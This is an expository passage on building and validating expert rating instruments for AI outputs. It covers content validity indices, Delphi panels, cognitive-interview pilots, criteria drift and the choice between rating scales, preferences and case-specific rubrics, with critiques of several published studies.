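The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is the best-known multi-round procedure. Panel members answer separately and do not know who gave which answer, which makes it easier for junior members to disagree with senior ones. The first round often includes open questions so that members can propose items as well as rate them. An organiser then sends members a summary of the ratings and reasons with a revised list, and they rate the items again after reading the summary. The rounds stop when the ratings meet a preset rule for consensus or after a set number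 of rounds.

Suppose five of the hospital's nine panel members rate the item "The reply mentions emergency symptoms" as relevant, and the other four explain that it would penalise a good reply about dry skin. Their explanation is more useful here than the ratings because it shows the organiser what to change. The organiser revises the item to "The reply mentions the emergency symptoms on the hospital's list for this complaint", and in the next round eight members rate it as relevant.

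Agreement can also rise because panel members drift towards the majority or because dissenters drop out. By the final Delphi round, members have seen each other's views, so an index based on their ratings does not mean the same as one based on independent ratings. A careful report therefore includes the ratings from every round and how many members dropped out.

### Turning the panel's ratings into an index

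The psychologist C. H. Lawshe introduced the *content validity ratio* (CVR) in 1975. Each member calls an item essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If n of N members choose "essential", then

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The content validity ratio (CVR) is −1 if no panel member calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and 1 if everyone does. If 9 of 10 members call it essential, CVR = (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. The minimum acceptable ratio depends on the size of the panel, because a small panel is more likely to agree by chance. Ghasempour and colleagues used the minimum of 0.56 that Lawshe's table gives for 12 experts. Nine votes out of 12 give 0.50 and ten give 0.67, so an item needed at least ten votes.

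The *content validity index* (CVI) uses relevance instead, a looser standard because an item can be relevant without being essential. Members rate each item's relevance from 1 to 4, and the item-level index (I-CVI) is the share who give it a 3 or a 4. If 5 of 6 members do so, the I-CVI is 0.83.

Some of that agreement could be luck. Polit, Beck and Owen (2007), in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?*, corrected for it with a modified kappa:

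k = (I-CVI − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that exactly this many members would endorse the item if each decided by coin toss. For 5 of 6 members, six of the 64 equally likely outcomes contain five endorsements, so p = 6/64 = 0.094 and k = (0.833 − 0.094)/(1 − 0.094) = 0.82. Researchers usually call values of k above 0.74 excellent.

The scale-level index (S-CVI), which covers a whole instrument, has two versions. S-CVI/Ave (average) is the mean of the I-CVIs, and S-CVI/UA (universal agreement) is the share of items that every member rated relevant. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that nurse researchers used both, sometimes without indicating which.

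The two versions can differ widely. Wijekoon and colleagues kept 18 items, which scored 0.88 on the average version but only 0.22 on the universal version because the panel was unanimous about just four of them. The low figure mostly reflects the size of the panel. If 13 people each had an independent 88 per cent chance of calling any given item relevant, they would be unanimous on only about 20 per cent of items, compared with 68 per cent for three such people. Universal agreement is therefore easier to reach with a small panel. The average can hide a poor item, since nine items at 1.00 and one at 0.30 still average 0.93.

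| Index | Usual minimum | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| CVR | Depends on panel size, e.g. 0.56 for 12 members | Lawshe, 1975 |
| I-CVI | 1.00 for up to five members, 0.78 for larger panels | Lynn, 1986 |
| I-CVI, later rule | 0.78 for three or more members | Polit, Beck and Owen |
| S-CVI/Ave | 0.90 | Polit and Beck |
| S-CVI/UA | 0.80 | An older convention for S-CVI |

The two rules for I-CVI can lead to different decisions when a panel has five experts. If four of them rate an item relevant, its I-CVI is 0.80, which passes the later rule but fails Lynn's. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) still applied Lynn's rule in *Validation of the Simplified Chinese Clear Communication Index Using Diabetes Education Materials*, but their panel had seven experts, so the threshold was only 0.78.

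Researchers also lower the limits. Wijekoon and colleagues set theirs at 0.75, which let them keep four items that 10 of 13 experts had rated relevant (0.77). The decision is defensible, because the modified kappa for those items is 0.76 and the researchers planned to examine them again in a pilot study. But they calculated the S-CVI of 0.88 after removing the 14 weakest items, so it describes the items they selected, not the original draft.

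### How the Explanation Satisfaction Scale passed its panel

Hoffman and colleagues applied the CVR to the nine items of their scale, which has been influential in explainable AI. They collected ratings from 35 people at a meeting of researchers in an explainable-AI programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Most were computer scientists, engineers or other researchers, and three called themselves psychologists. Each person rated every item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary for measuring satisfaction with an explanation.

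The researchers then counted "useful" votes together with "essential" ones, although Lawshe's formula counts only "essential" votes. If 15 of 35 people call an item essential, 13 call it useful and seven call it unnecessary, Lawshe's ratio is (15 − 17.5)/17.5 = −0.14, and the item would fail. Including the "useful" votes raises the ratio to (28 − 17.5)/17.5 = 0.60, and the item would pass comfortably.

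Even with the lenient count, the average was 0.43 both among people with doctorates and among those who called themselves researchers, compared with 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.57 among the rest. Hoffman and colleagues cited a critical value of 0.50 but considered the whole range reasonably high agreement, given the size of the panel. These figures show only that most of the panel thought the items at least useful, whereas a reader familiar with the CVR would assume that most thought them essential.

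Many participants found item 4, "contains irrelevant details", confusing, and the researchers dropped it. It was the only item on which agreement counted against an explanation. The scale still has an item on whether the explanation gives enough detail but none on whether it gives too much, so a padded explanation may lose no points. The confusion was a good reason to reword the item, but deleting it left part of the construct unmeasured.

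The choice of panel is also open to doubt. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system, but the panel consisted mainly of people who research or build such systems. Later researchers have still relied on the panel's ratings. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), for example, cites the CVR study and then uses a similar list of questions with a narrower focus. Because the items changed, the earlier ratings give reason to expect that the new items are relevant but are not direct evidence of their relevance.

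### What a high index leaves open

A very small panel can give an item a perfect I-CVI of 1.00 by chance. If two experts each tossed a coin for every item, a quarter of the items would get that score. If each expert instead approved 90 per cent of items at random, 81 per cent would. The modified kappa does not correct this, because it equals 1 whenever all the experts approve an item, however few experts there are.

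Jan, Aljasser and colleagues (2026) used two experts to assess an Arabic version of the International Olympic Committee's form for recording sports injuries (*Arabic translation, cultural adaptation, and preliminary validation of the International Olympic Committee*), and warned that so small a panel can inflate agreement. They reported I-CVIs from 0.86 to 1.00, but two experts can produce only 0, 0.5 or 1 for each item, so the 0.86 cannot be right for the panel they describe. The review of the CLEAR tool for rating AI-generated health information also involved just two physicians.

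Adding panel members does not solve the problem of missing items, because members rate only the items on the list. Suppose the hospital's draft has six items on tone, layout and clarity, and all ten panel members rate all six as relevant. Every index in the table equals 1.00, except the CVR, which depends on a different question, yet the form has no item on dangerous advice. The team has to add an open question about what is missing. It should also have the panel match each item to a part of the definition, which would show any part with no items or only one vague item. Mapping DISCERN against a definition that included factual accuracy would show the same kind of gap.

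A panel that wrote the items is also a poor judge of them. People seldom rate their own items as irrelevant, and they know what they meant, so they may not notice unclear wording. Wijekoon and colleagues avoided this by writing the items within the research team and having outside specialists rate them. If the hospital has too few experts for two separate groups, it should at least report how many people both wrote and rated items.

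### Exam questions with high indices and almost no agreement

In *Chatbots' Role in Generating Single Best Answer Questions*, Abouzeid, Wassef and colleagues (2025) had four chatbots write multiple-choice questions for ten learning objectives in a British medical course. Seven teaching staff rated 39 of the questions from 1 to 4 for relevance, clarity and several kinds of accuracy. Nearly all the I-CVIs were between 0.83 and 1.00, and the scale-level index was about 0.9 for three chatbots and 0.83 for Bing. But Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on the same scale as kappa, was 0.016, which seems to contradict the high validity indices.

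Both results can hold because they concern different things. The I-CVI is high when most raters approve of a question. Alpha is high when raters agree on which questions are better and which are worse. It compares the disagreement within questions with the disagreement expected from pooling all the ratings:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The published indices for one chatbot, Gemini, illustrate this. All seven assessors approved four of its ten questions, and six of the seven approved each of the others. That makes 64 approvals and six objections, for an average I-CVI of 0.91. For each question with one objection, 12 of the 42 ordered pairs of raters disagree, so the average disagreement over the ten questions is 0.171. Two ratings drawn at random from all 70 would disagree with probability 0.159. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.171/0.159 = −0.08, which means agreement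 was slightly worse than chance, because no two objections fell on the same question.

The published alpha may come from the full four-point ratings, but those were also near the top of the scale, with averages between 3.2 and 3.9. When nearly every rating is high, there is little variation from which to calculate alpha. The questions may all have been about equally good, or the assessors may have been unable to detect the differences between them. The second explanation deserves attention because another part of the same study found plenty of flaws, including many questions that tested recall when they should have tested the use of knowledge. Including some questions with known faults would have helped to show which explanation was right.

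Abouzeid and colleagues label their scale-level figures as universal agreement, but the figures are averages. Universal agreement was actually 0.40, or four questions in ten, for three of the chatbots. Bing produced only nine questions, and its 0.83 appears to count the missing one as zero. Its nine questions average 0.92, so the lower figure reflects Bing's failure to answer one prompt and doesn't measure the relevance of the other questions.

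In this study, "content validity" refers to the exam questions the AI produced. An exam is an instrument because it measures students, and its questions are its items. The seven assessors judged whether the AI's output would make suitable items for that exam, so the indices provide no evidence about whether the form they used to record their ratings covers what makes a good exam question. Similarly, in a study of clinical summaries, the share of doctors who approve of a summary is a score for the summary and does not validate the scoring form.

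### Language models as panel members

Recruiting experts takes time, and some researchers have tried replacing part of the panel with language models. Boone, Loban and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models*, using two questionnaires about trust between doctors and the families of children in emergency or surgical care. They told Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4 to take roles such as paediatric surgeon or parent and rate each item from 1 to 9, while human experts rated the same items independently. The first round took the human panel two weeks and the models two hours.

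The researchers counted an item as relevant for a panel if at least two-thirds of the panel's members rated it 7 or higher. On this measure, the human and artificial panels agreed on 89 to 100 per cent of items. The models gave higher ratings than the humans in six of eight comparisons, though only one difference was statistically significant.

Those percentages were easy to reach because the lists contained few items that anybody rejected. In the second round, the model and human panels both approved every item in the doctors' questionnaire, which gives 100 per cent agreement. A model panel that approved every item without reading it would have had the same result. The human ratings also repeated the pattern from the exam study. In one part of the first round, the human S-CVI/Ave was 0.80, which met the researchers' threshold, but agreement among the three experts was only 0.20 on a kappa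 scale.

Combining the panels also makes the evidence look stronger than it is if the artificial experts are counted as independent people. In the first round, 15 of them joined three human experts for the families' questionnaire, so the models supplied 83 per cent of the votes. For one part of the questionnaire, the index rose from 0.89 for the human panel to 0.98 for the combined one. But the 15 were three models each playing five roles, and a model's answers in different roles are likely to share the same tendencies.

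In the study's most useful decision, four of seven human experts voted to remove an item about whether the doctor was honest, because it overlapped with one about transparency. The honesty item had I-CVIs of 0.97 and 0.94, but a relevance index cannot detect redundancy, since two nearly identical items can both be highly relevant.

*Are LLMs better expert judges?* gives stronger evidence that models can reject bad items, because its item list included control items unrelated to the construct. The study compared eleven language models with psychology students and academic experts. The researchers queried each model repeatedly and treated its responses as a panel. Agreement within the panel was almost perfect for several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, and these models identified the irrelevant items more accurately than the human panels did. When the researchers treated single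 runs of different models as separate judges, agreement stayed high and the judges identified every control item.

This makes a language model a reasonable first screen for a draft, especially for a team that would otherwise consult two colleagues. But the planted items were far from the construct, and the researchers recommend using models alongside human experts. The hospital's draft is more likely to contain two items that penalise the same fault, or to lack one on false reassurance, than to contain an item about parking. A model playing a patient also cannot show what a real patient believed after reading a reply. A harder test would plant overlapping items, remove an important one, and check whether either kind of panel detected the changes.

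## Pilot testing with domain experts

Panel members can call every item relevant without ever using the form. In a *pilot test*, people who resemble the future raters try the draft instrument on sample outputs before the main study. The main method, *cognitive interviewing*, comes from survey research. As *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* describes it, an interviewer gives people the draft questions and asks them to explain how they arrived at their answers.

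The interviews are necessary because a completed form doesn't show whether the rater understood it. *Women view key sexual behaviours as the trigger for the onset*, a health study that tested its questionnaire with such interviews, notes that people often answer questions they have not understood.

### One round of a pilot

Suppose the hospital wants to try out a draft form for its patient chatbot. It starts by choosing about a dozen replies that range from dangerous to excellent, vary in length and come from more than one chatbot. Each item on the form needs at least one reply that should pass and one that should fail. A random dozen may contain no dangerous replies, so the hospital may have to add some known bad ones or edit an error into a good one.

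Testers should have the same professions as the future raters and should not have written or reviewed the items. Each tester scores the replies alone while thinking aloud. The interviewer then goes through the form item by item and asks what the tester took a word to mean, which sentence decided the score, and where the tester hesitated. Interviewers can also ask these questions during the scoring, when the tester's reasoning is fresh, but this interrupts it. Testers who have to explain every score probably read more carefully than raters with 200 replies to score, so they should also score a few replies at normal speed.

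Next, the developers compare the scores and the explanations. For example, three doctors might apply the item "Following this reply could delay care that the patient needs" to a reply that tells a woman with a swollen calf to rest it for a week. One doctor answers yes because the week's rest would delay a test for a clot. Another answers yes because she thinks nobody with a swollen leg should consult a chatbot, so she would answer yes for any reply about a swollen leg, however good. A third answers no because he thinks a strain is much more likely and a week's rest is safe. He understands the item but disagrees about the medicine. The developers need to reword the item because of how the second doctor interpreted it, but her score matched the first doctor's, so with the scores alone they would have tried to fix the item because of the third doctor's answer.

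A tester can have trouble with an item that isn't faulty. *Assessing the application of non-pharmacological interventions for people with dementia*, a study in German nursing homes, describes two approaches from survey methodology to identifying problematic questions. Fowler classes a question as problematic if at least 15 per cent of respondents have trouble with it, while Willis argues that a count is not enough to decide. Only Willis's approach is workable in a small pilot, because with six testers or fewer, one person is more than 15 per cent of the group, and Fowler's rule would flag every item that anyone had trouble with. The developers have to decide whether another careful rater could make the same mistake.

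They then revise the form and repeat the round with new testers, because the earlier ones have learned what the items are supposed to mean. The hospital should decide in advance when to stop, for example after two rounds in a row that lead to no changes. Otherwise it will be tempted to stop when money runs out or the scores look good.

### Finding faults, training raters and estimating reliability

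Researchers use the word "pilot" for three different jobs, which need different people and produce different results.

| Aim | Who takes part | What they do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find faults in the items | People new to the form | Score aloud and answer an interviewer's questions | A list of problems and revisions |
| Train the raters | The raters of the main study | Score the same texts, discuss differences and agree on rules | Raters who apply the form in the same way |
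| Estimate reliability | Raters with the same preparation as those in the main study | Score alone, with a form that no longer changes | A coefficient of agreement |

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-platform evaluation of LLM-generated educational texts on cardiac myxoma*, used a pilot to train raters. Two raters had to use existing instruments to score 540 AI-written texts about a rare heart tumour. They first wrote detailed scoring criteria based on the manuals, tried them on 30 texts and settled the final rules. The reported kappa was 0.887. This is a sensible way to prepare raters, but the kappa measures agreement between two people who worked out the rules together. A third person with only the published instruments might score quite differently. Training can also hide a faulty item, because the raters come to share an understanding of it that isn't on the form.

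Some teams skip the pilot. Alshahrani, Alsabaani and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine*, state that they ran no separate pilot and relied on a three-round Delphi process. The panel members were the investigators, who had also written the 15 questions and the reference answers. Their review may well have improved the questions, but it did not test the accuracy and completeness scales on sample answers before scoring began.

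A well-run pilot can show that raters understand the items as the developers meant them and that the scales are usable. It can also reveal missing items, when testers notice faults in a reply and have nowhere to record them. It cannot show that the scores measure the construct. Ten doctors could all read "accurate" as intended, use the scale without difficulty, and still overlook a wrong dose because none of them prescribes the drug. To detect this, the developers would need to test raters on replies whose errors are known from another source. The few errors planted in a pilot give only a hint, since obvious mistakes in a dozen replies are easy to catch.

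### How many testers

If a fault would trip a share p of all raters, the probability that it trips at least one of n testers is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a fault that trips one rater in five, this is 1 − 0.8^n.

| Testers | Fault trips 1 rater in 5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 23% |
| 12 | 93% | 72% | 46% |
| 15 | 96% | 79% | 54% |
| 30 | over 99% | 96% | 79% |

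These figures are a best case because they assume that the interviewer notices every misreading. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, include in their model the chance that an interview detects a problem. If interviews reveal only half of all misreadings, three testers have a 27 per cent chance of revealing a fault that misleads one rater in five. That is the same chance as for a fault that misleads one rater in ten and is always noticed.

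Experiments with survey questions suggest that small pilot tests can miss serious problems. In *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings* (2006), researchers drew samples of 5 to 50 from a set of 90 cognitive interviews. Small samples missed many problems, including some serious ones, and even samples of 50 missed a few. Blair and Conrad likewise found that serious problems missed by small samples turned up consistently in larger ones. Doctors who rate AI replies may need fewer interviews than the public because their shared training should lead them to interpret technical terms similarly, but it also gives them the same blind spots.

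Survey researchers usually recommend more testers than AI evaluators use. *The devil is in the detail*, an article on surveys in global health, reports that new problems largely stopped appearing after 20 to 25 people had been tested over three rounds. It also cites Willis's advice to use 8 to 12 people per round for one to three rounds. *Development of the Parental Experience with Care for Children with Serious Illnesses* used the formula above to set its sample at 12 parents, which gave a 72 per cent chance of finding an omission that one parent in ten would consider significant. By contrast, the PDSQI-9, a form for rating AI summaries of patient records, had three pilot testers, and QAMAI, a form for rating AI answers to medical questions, had five. Three testers are slightly more likely to miss than to find a fault that would affect one rater in five.

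Splitting the testers into rounds is usually better than seeing them all at once. Three rounds of five give the same 96 per cent chance of encountering a fault that was there from the start, and the later rounds also test the revisions. However, only the last five testers can encounter a fault introduced in the revision before the final round, and nobody tests an item that the team rewrites after that round.

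### Eight invented statements: the CLEAR tool

The pilot test of CLEAR, an early form for rating health information from chatbots, had plenty of testers but used unsuitable texts. The form has five items, covering completeness, lack of false information, evidence, appropriateness and relevance. *Pilot Testing of a Tool to Standardize the Assessment of the Quality* (Sallam, Barakat and Sallam, 2023) reports that two physicians first reviewed the form and suggested minor changes of wording. The researchers then recruited 32 health professionals they knew, including 14 physicians and 11 nurses, who scored eight statements on every item, from 1 for poor to 5 for excellent, and gave feedback in person.

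The researchers wrote the statements themselves. One is a single sentence about how lifestyle changes can prevent type 2 diabetes. Another claims that smoking is completely harmless, and a third recommends large daily amounts of cinnamon as a cure for high blood pressure. No statement is longer than three sentences, whereas a chatbot's answer may contain one wrong sentence among several paragraphs of correct advice. The statements also don't answer any question, so a tester scoring completeness or relevance must guess what the text was supposed to cover.

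The pilot statements also covered the wrong range of quality. Seven of the eight averaged above 19 or below 9 out of 25. When two of the researchers later scored 20 real chatbot answers with the final form, 19 of the answers got 19 points or more. The pilot had mostly tested whether the form could separate sound advice from nonsense, although in practice it had to separate good answers from very good ones.

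Sallam and colleagues also reported Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items of an instrument vary together. It ranged from 0.669 to 0.981 across the eight statements. For k items,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

A vague statement that AIDS is concerning and that people should eat well and exercise to stay safe has the highest value. The variances of its five items sum to 6.72 and the variance of the total is 31.23, so alpha is 1.25 × (1 − 6.72/31.23) = 0.981, which implies an average correlation of about 0.91 between items. The items' average scores were also nearly identical, between 1.75 and 1.88.

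Values this high may mean that testers formed one overall impression and recorded it five times, which psychologists call the *halo effect*. The statements were not equally bad in all five ways. For example, the claim that smoking is harmless is brief, clear and on topic, yet it averaged 1.44 for appropriateness, which covered clarity and brevity, and 1.28 for relevance. The testers apparently marked it down on every item because it was false.

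Sallam and colleagues calculated alpha separately for each statement, so each value reflects differences between testers, not between texts. A mix of generous and harsh testers would produce a high alpha even if none of them could tell a good text from a bad one. The lowest alpha, 0.669, was for the smoking statement, but it doesn't indicate that the items were worse. All 32 testers gave that statement the minimum score for evidence, and all but one gave it the minimum for lack of false information, so there was little variation for the items to share.

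After the pilot, the researchers shortened the items, which changed their meaning as well as their style. The first item had covered both too little and too much information, but a padded answer can easily satisfy the new wording, "Is the content sufficient?" The item on appropriateness no longer mentions ambiguity or organisation. The new wording also fits the scale badly, because "Is the content accurate?" calls for a yes or no, while raters have to choose between "excellent" and "poor". Another round of interviews might have caught this. Sallam and colleagues name the small group of acquaintances and the artificial statements as limitations, and call for outside validation.

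### A threshold fixed in advance: the AQAT:RoB

The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool: Risk of Bias (AQAT:RoB) is a form for appraising studies in which people judge AI answers to medical questions. It applies to the studies rather than the answers, but its pilot is unusually well documented. In *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) developed the form with a Delphi panel of 19 people, including clinicians, computer scientists and two patient partners. They then had two physicians independently appraise the same 16 studies, drawn at random from 319.

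Ye and colleagues ran this pilot to estimate reliability, and they gave the four physicians no training because they wanted a conservative estimate. However, two of the physicians, Steven Katz and Jacob Jaremko, had rated the draft items as members of the Delphi panel, though they did not take part in the later consensus meeting. The other two, Juel Chowdhury and Abdullah Abass, had no role in developing the form. Two newcomers might agree less often than a pair that includes a former panel member.

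Ye and colleagues decided beforehand to keep revising until the evaluators reached more than 80 per cent agreement and a kappa of at least 0.60. The evaluators reached 82.8 per cent and 0.63, so development stopped. In response to peer review, the team then proposed removing two domains, reporting and conflicts of interest, from the scored form, and the whole panel voted in favour. Without these domains, agreement was 86.1 per cent and kappa was 0.70.

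Nobody appraised the studies again, so the improvement came from leaving out ratings. The percentages correspond to agreement on 159 of 192 pairs of ratings before the change and 124 of 144 afterwards, so the evaluators had agreed on 35 of the 48 removed pairs, or 73 per cent. The team had a good conceptual reason for the change, since poor reporting is not itself a mechanism of bias. But the rise from 0.63 to 0.70 is not evidence that revision made any item clearer.

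An overall threshold can also hide a weak domain. The domain on how researchers chose which AI answers to assess had a kappa of only 0.30, with agreement on 11 of the 16 studies. The domain on how they selected questions had a kappa of 0.86, with agreement on 15. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that strong domains can compensate for weak ones under their rule, and they describe the weak domain as experimental. A minimum for each domain would have been safer, but it would need more than 16 studies, because a single disagreement changes a domain's agreement rate by six percentage points.

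The coefficient doesn't show why the evaluators disagreed. Perhaps some papers did not mention how many answers the researchers had generated, and one evaluator assumed a single answer and rated the risk as low while the other chose "unclear". If so, one sentence in the instructions could fix the problem. Interviewing the evaluators about the five disputed studies would have been an easy way to find out.

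### Why criteria change when experts see outputs

Testers often want to change what a form covers as well as how it is worded. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this *criteria drift*. They watched nine software developers use a tool for writing automatic checks of AI outputs. In most sessions the model had to extract named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. As the developers graded outputs good or bad, they found unexpected kinds of error and wanted to add criteria.

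They also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two developers at first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of them twice mentioned giving a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier ones. Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading.

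These developers were not experts in a subject such as medicine, and experts might have firmer standards. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) studied five dietitians and five mathematics teachers, along with lay users and language models. For each of three tasks, the experts first read only the prompt, such as a request for breakfast recommendations, and spent about 10 minutes writing criteria. They then read replies from three models and spent about 15 minutes refining or adding to their criteria.

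Before seeing any replies, the experts drew on their professional knowledge. One dietitian set limits for the sugar, fibre and protein in a cereal, and several wanted the model to ask follow-up questions. The experts then found problems in the replies that nobody had listed. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after a model recommended them for weight loss. After reading an overlong explanation of quadratic equations, a teacher added that the reply should not describe what the discriminant does.

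The experts' attention also shifted towards presentation. The average number of criteria per dietitian rose from zero to 1.4 for visual formatting and from zero to 4.2 for ease of understanding, but fell from 2.6 to 0.6 for follow-up questions. The later figures count only new and refined criteria, so the dietitians had not necessarily abandoned their earlier ones.

It is harder to tell how much of this change the replies caused, because Szymanski and colleagues had no comparison group that spent a second session thinking about the prompt without seeing the replies. Some of the additions might have come from the extra time. They also did not test whether the later criteria produce better scores.

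### Better criteria or a closer fit to one model

Szymanski and colleagues found signs of both genuine drift and something resembling *overfitting*, in which a machine-learning model fits its training data too closely to work well on other data. When one reply opened by calling a product a poor choice, a dietitian added that a reply should say right away whether a product is ideal. That could be a sound principle, or the dietitian may have just liked the layout of that reply.

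A revision improves validity if the expert can justify it from the definition of the construct, without pointing to the output that prompted it. The hospital's definition of unsafe advice includes advice that would cause harm if followed, so an item on harmful diets belongs on the form even if nobody thought of it before the pilot. But an item that names the paleo diet and carb cycling would catch only mistakes that these models made. An item that asks whether the reply recommends a diet that is unsafe for this patient would also catch mistakes by later models, and the instructions could give the two diets as examples.

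Relaxing a criterion calls for more scrutiny than adding one. If an occasional error would not matter to anyone using the list, the developers who accepted a few wrong entities may have corrected a rule that was too strict. Otherwise, they lowered the standard to what the model could achieve. The hospital would also be lowering its standard if it dropped the item on emergency symptoms because every chatbot in the pilot failed it. It helps to imagine that a nurse had written the replies and ask whether the change would still seem right.

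Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any output and return later to review outputs slowly. The hospital could also keep one chatbot's replies out of the pilot until it has finished revising the form. If new testers then review those replies and ask for several more items, the form probably fits the earlier chatbots too closely. Cronbach and Meehl apply the same logic when they demand fresh data after a change of theory. The hospital should also record the reason for each change, rescore any replies that raters judged under the old version, and return to the panel if the form's coverage has changed.

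A piloted form can still become outdated. The dietitians and teachers were reacting to replies from 2024 models, and later models may produce errors that none of those replies contained. When the hospital changes chatbots, a short new pilot would cost much less than running a main study with an item missing from the form.

### Tutoring rubrics

Google's rubric for LearnLM, a family of models for teaching, changed between two large studies. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) worked with teachers to turn five principles, such as encouraging active learning and managing cognitive load, into items about a tutor's behaviour. They called the result a first attempt. They refined their study protocols continually, using participants' feedback, statistical analysis and their own observations, rather than through a single pilot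 of the kind described above.

In one part of the study, teaching experts rated each message from the tutor on nine items. They first judged whether the tutor should show a behaviour at that point, such as identifying a student's mistake, and then whether it did. The instructions described every behaviour and gave good and bad examples. Even so, *SPHERE* (2025), a scheme for documenting evaluations of human-AI systems, reports low agreement among the experts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.3). Interviews would help show whether the experts read the items differently or held different views of good teaching.

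In another part, experts rated whole conversations on 27 statements and could mark any of them "not applicable". Most comparisons between the two tutors used more than 100 pairs of conversations, but the item on adapting to a frustrated student had only 38 pairs, and the item on guiding students to discover their own mistakes had 44. The conversations rarely gave the tutors an opportunity to show these behaviours, so rewording the items would not help. Developers can spot this problem in a pilot by counting the "not applicable" answers for each item, then choose conversations in which students get frustrated or make mistakes.

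The rubric also contained two competing items. One rewards a tutor for not giving away answers too quickly, and the other for not withholding information behind too many questions. After complaints that earlier models asked unnecessary questions, Google's researchers steered later versions away from this. Scores then fell on the first item and rose on the second. If the rubric had contained only the first item, the change would have looked like a loss of quality.

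For the second study, the LearnLM Team (2024) updated the rubric, which now had 29 questions, and wrote 49 scenarios, each specifying a learner's goals and personality. The team says it improved the scenarios' clarity and coverage, and it tried the same procedure in medical education. It had conducted over 20 follow-up interviews with organisations interested in the models, and concluded that good tutoring differs too much between settings for a single definition. Each scenario therefore came with its own instructions for the tutor. The team still considered it unclear how well high rubric scores translate into better learning, and finding out would require data on what students learn.

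## Choosing between rating scales, yes/no criteria and case-specific rubrics

The kind of answer an item takes determines which judgement the expert makes. A doctor who rates a reply's safety from 1 to 5 has to weigh everything in it, while one who answers "Does the reply mention emergency symptoms?" only has to look for them. The answer format also limits which differences the scores can record. If two replies both get a 4 for accuracy, the scores will not show that one has a wrong dose and the other an outdated statistic.

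AI evaluators mostly use four formats.

| Format | What the rater does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale, often called a Likert scale | Places one output on a numbered scale, such as 1 to 5 | Some raters are stricter than others, and a serious fault can disappear into a good overall level |
| Yes/no criteria | Decides whether the output has each listed feature | A fault that is not on the list costs nothing, and partial success has to count as yes or no |
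| Pairwise preference | Chooses the better of two outputs | Both outputs may be bad, and raters may choose for different reasons |
| Case-specific rubric | Checks the output against weighted criteria that somebody wrote for that case alone | The author of the rubric may leave out something important or weight it badly |

### One reply in three formats

In the earlier example, the chatbot advised the woman with the swollen calf to rest for a week and take ibuprofen, though she may have a blood clot. Suppose its reply is also friendly and well organised, and one of the hospital's clinicians judges it three times.

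She starts with a form of five items, each scored from 1 to 5. She gives the reply 5 for clarity, 5 for tone, 4 for relevance, 4 for accuracy and 2 for safety. The average is 4.0, which the hospital would probably report as good.

She then compares the reply with one from another chatbot, which tells the woman to massage the calf hard and offers nothing else. She prefers the first reply, so the first chatbot wins.

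Finally, she applies a rubric that a colleague wrote for this message before seeing any replies.

| Criterion | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Names a blood clot as a possible cause | 5 | No |
| Tells her to see a doctor the same day | 5 | No |
| Says that breathlessness or chest pain is an emergency | 4 | No |
| Warns against ibuprofen with blood thinners | 2 | No |
| Explains how to look after a strain | 2 | Yes |
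| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes |

The reply earns 4 of 20 points. Depending on the format, the hospital would conclude that the reply is good, that it is better than the other reply, or that it is dangerous. The clinician made no mistake in any of the three formats. Her form recorded the safety problem, but the average hid it. Her preference was sound, but choosing the better reply cannot show that both are unsafe.

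The rubric gives the right answer here because its author thought of a clot. A colleague who thought a strain was much more likely might have given 8 points to advice on strains, 4 to plain language, 4 to the ibuprofen warning and 4 to saying when to see a doctor. The same reply would then score 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent.

### What ratings and preferences record

The cleanest comparison of ratings with preferences used Chinese paintings rather than AI outputs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 paintings on five dimensions, such as composition and brush technique. Each expert judged the 50 paintings in one category, both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by choosing between them in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's choices into a ranking and measured how well the experts' rankings matched. Agreement, measured by Kendall's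 W (1 means identical rankings), was 0.795 for preferences and 0.697 for ratings.

This is probably because a strict expert and a generous one can give the same painting different ratings but still agree that it is better than another. Comparisons took much more work, since each expert made 612 per dimension but only 50 ratings, though their advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. Comparisons also only ranked the paintings, without showing whether the top one was any good. To fix this, Zhao and colleagues anchored the ranking to the 1-to-5 scale using paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on. The hospital could do the same with a few replies that its clinicians all consider safe or unsafe.

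The gain in agreement has been smaller with AI outputs. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators evaluated the same machine translations in three formats. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two without marking errors. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24 respectively for Chinese to English, and 0.23, 0.36 and 0.24 for English to German. Choosing without marking errors therefore produced only slightly more agreement than marking errors in single translations, but it cost about a third less.

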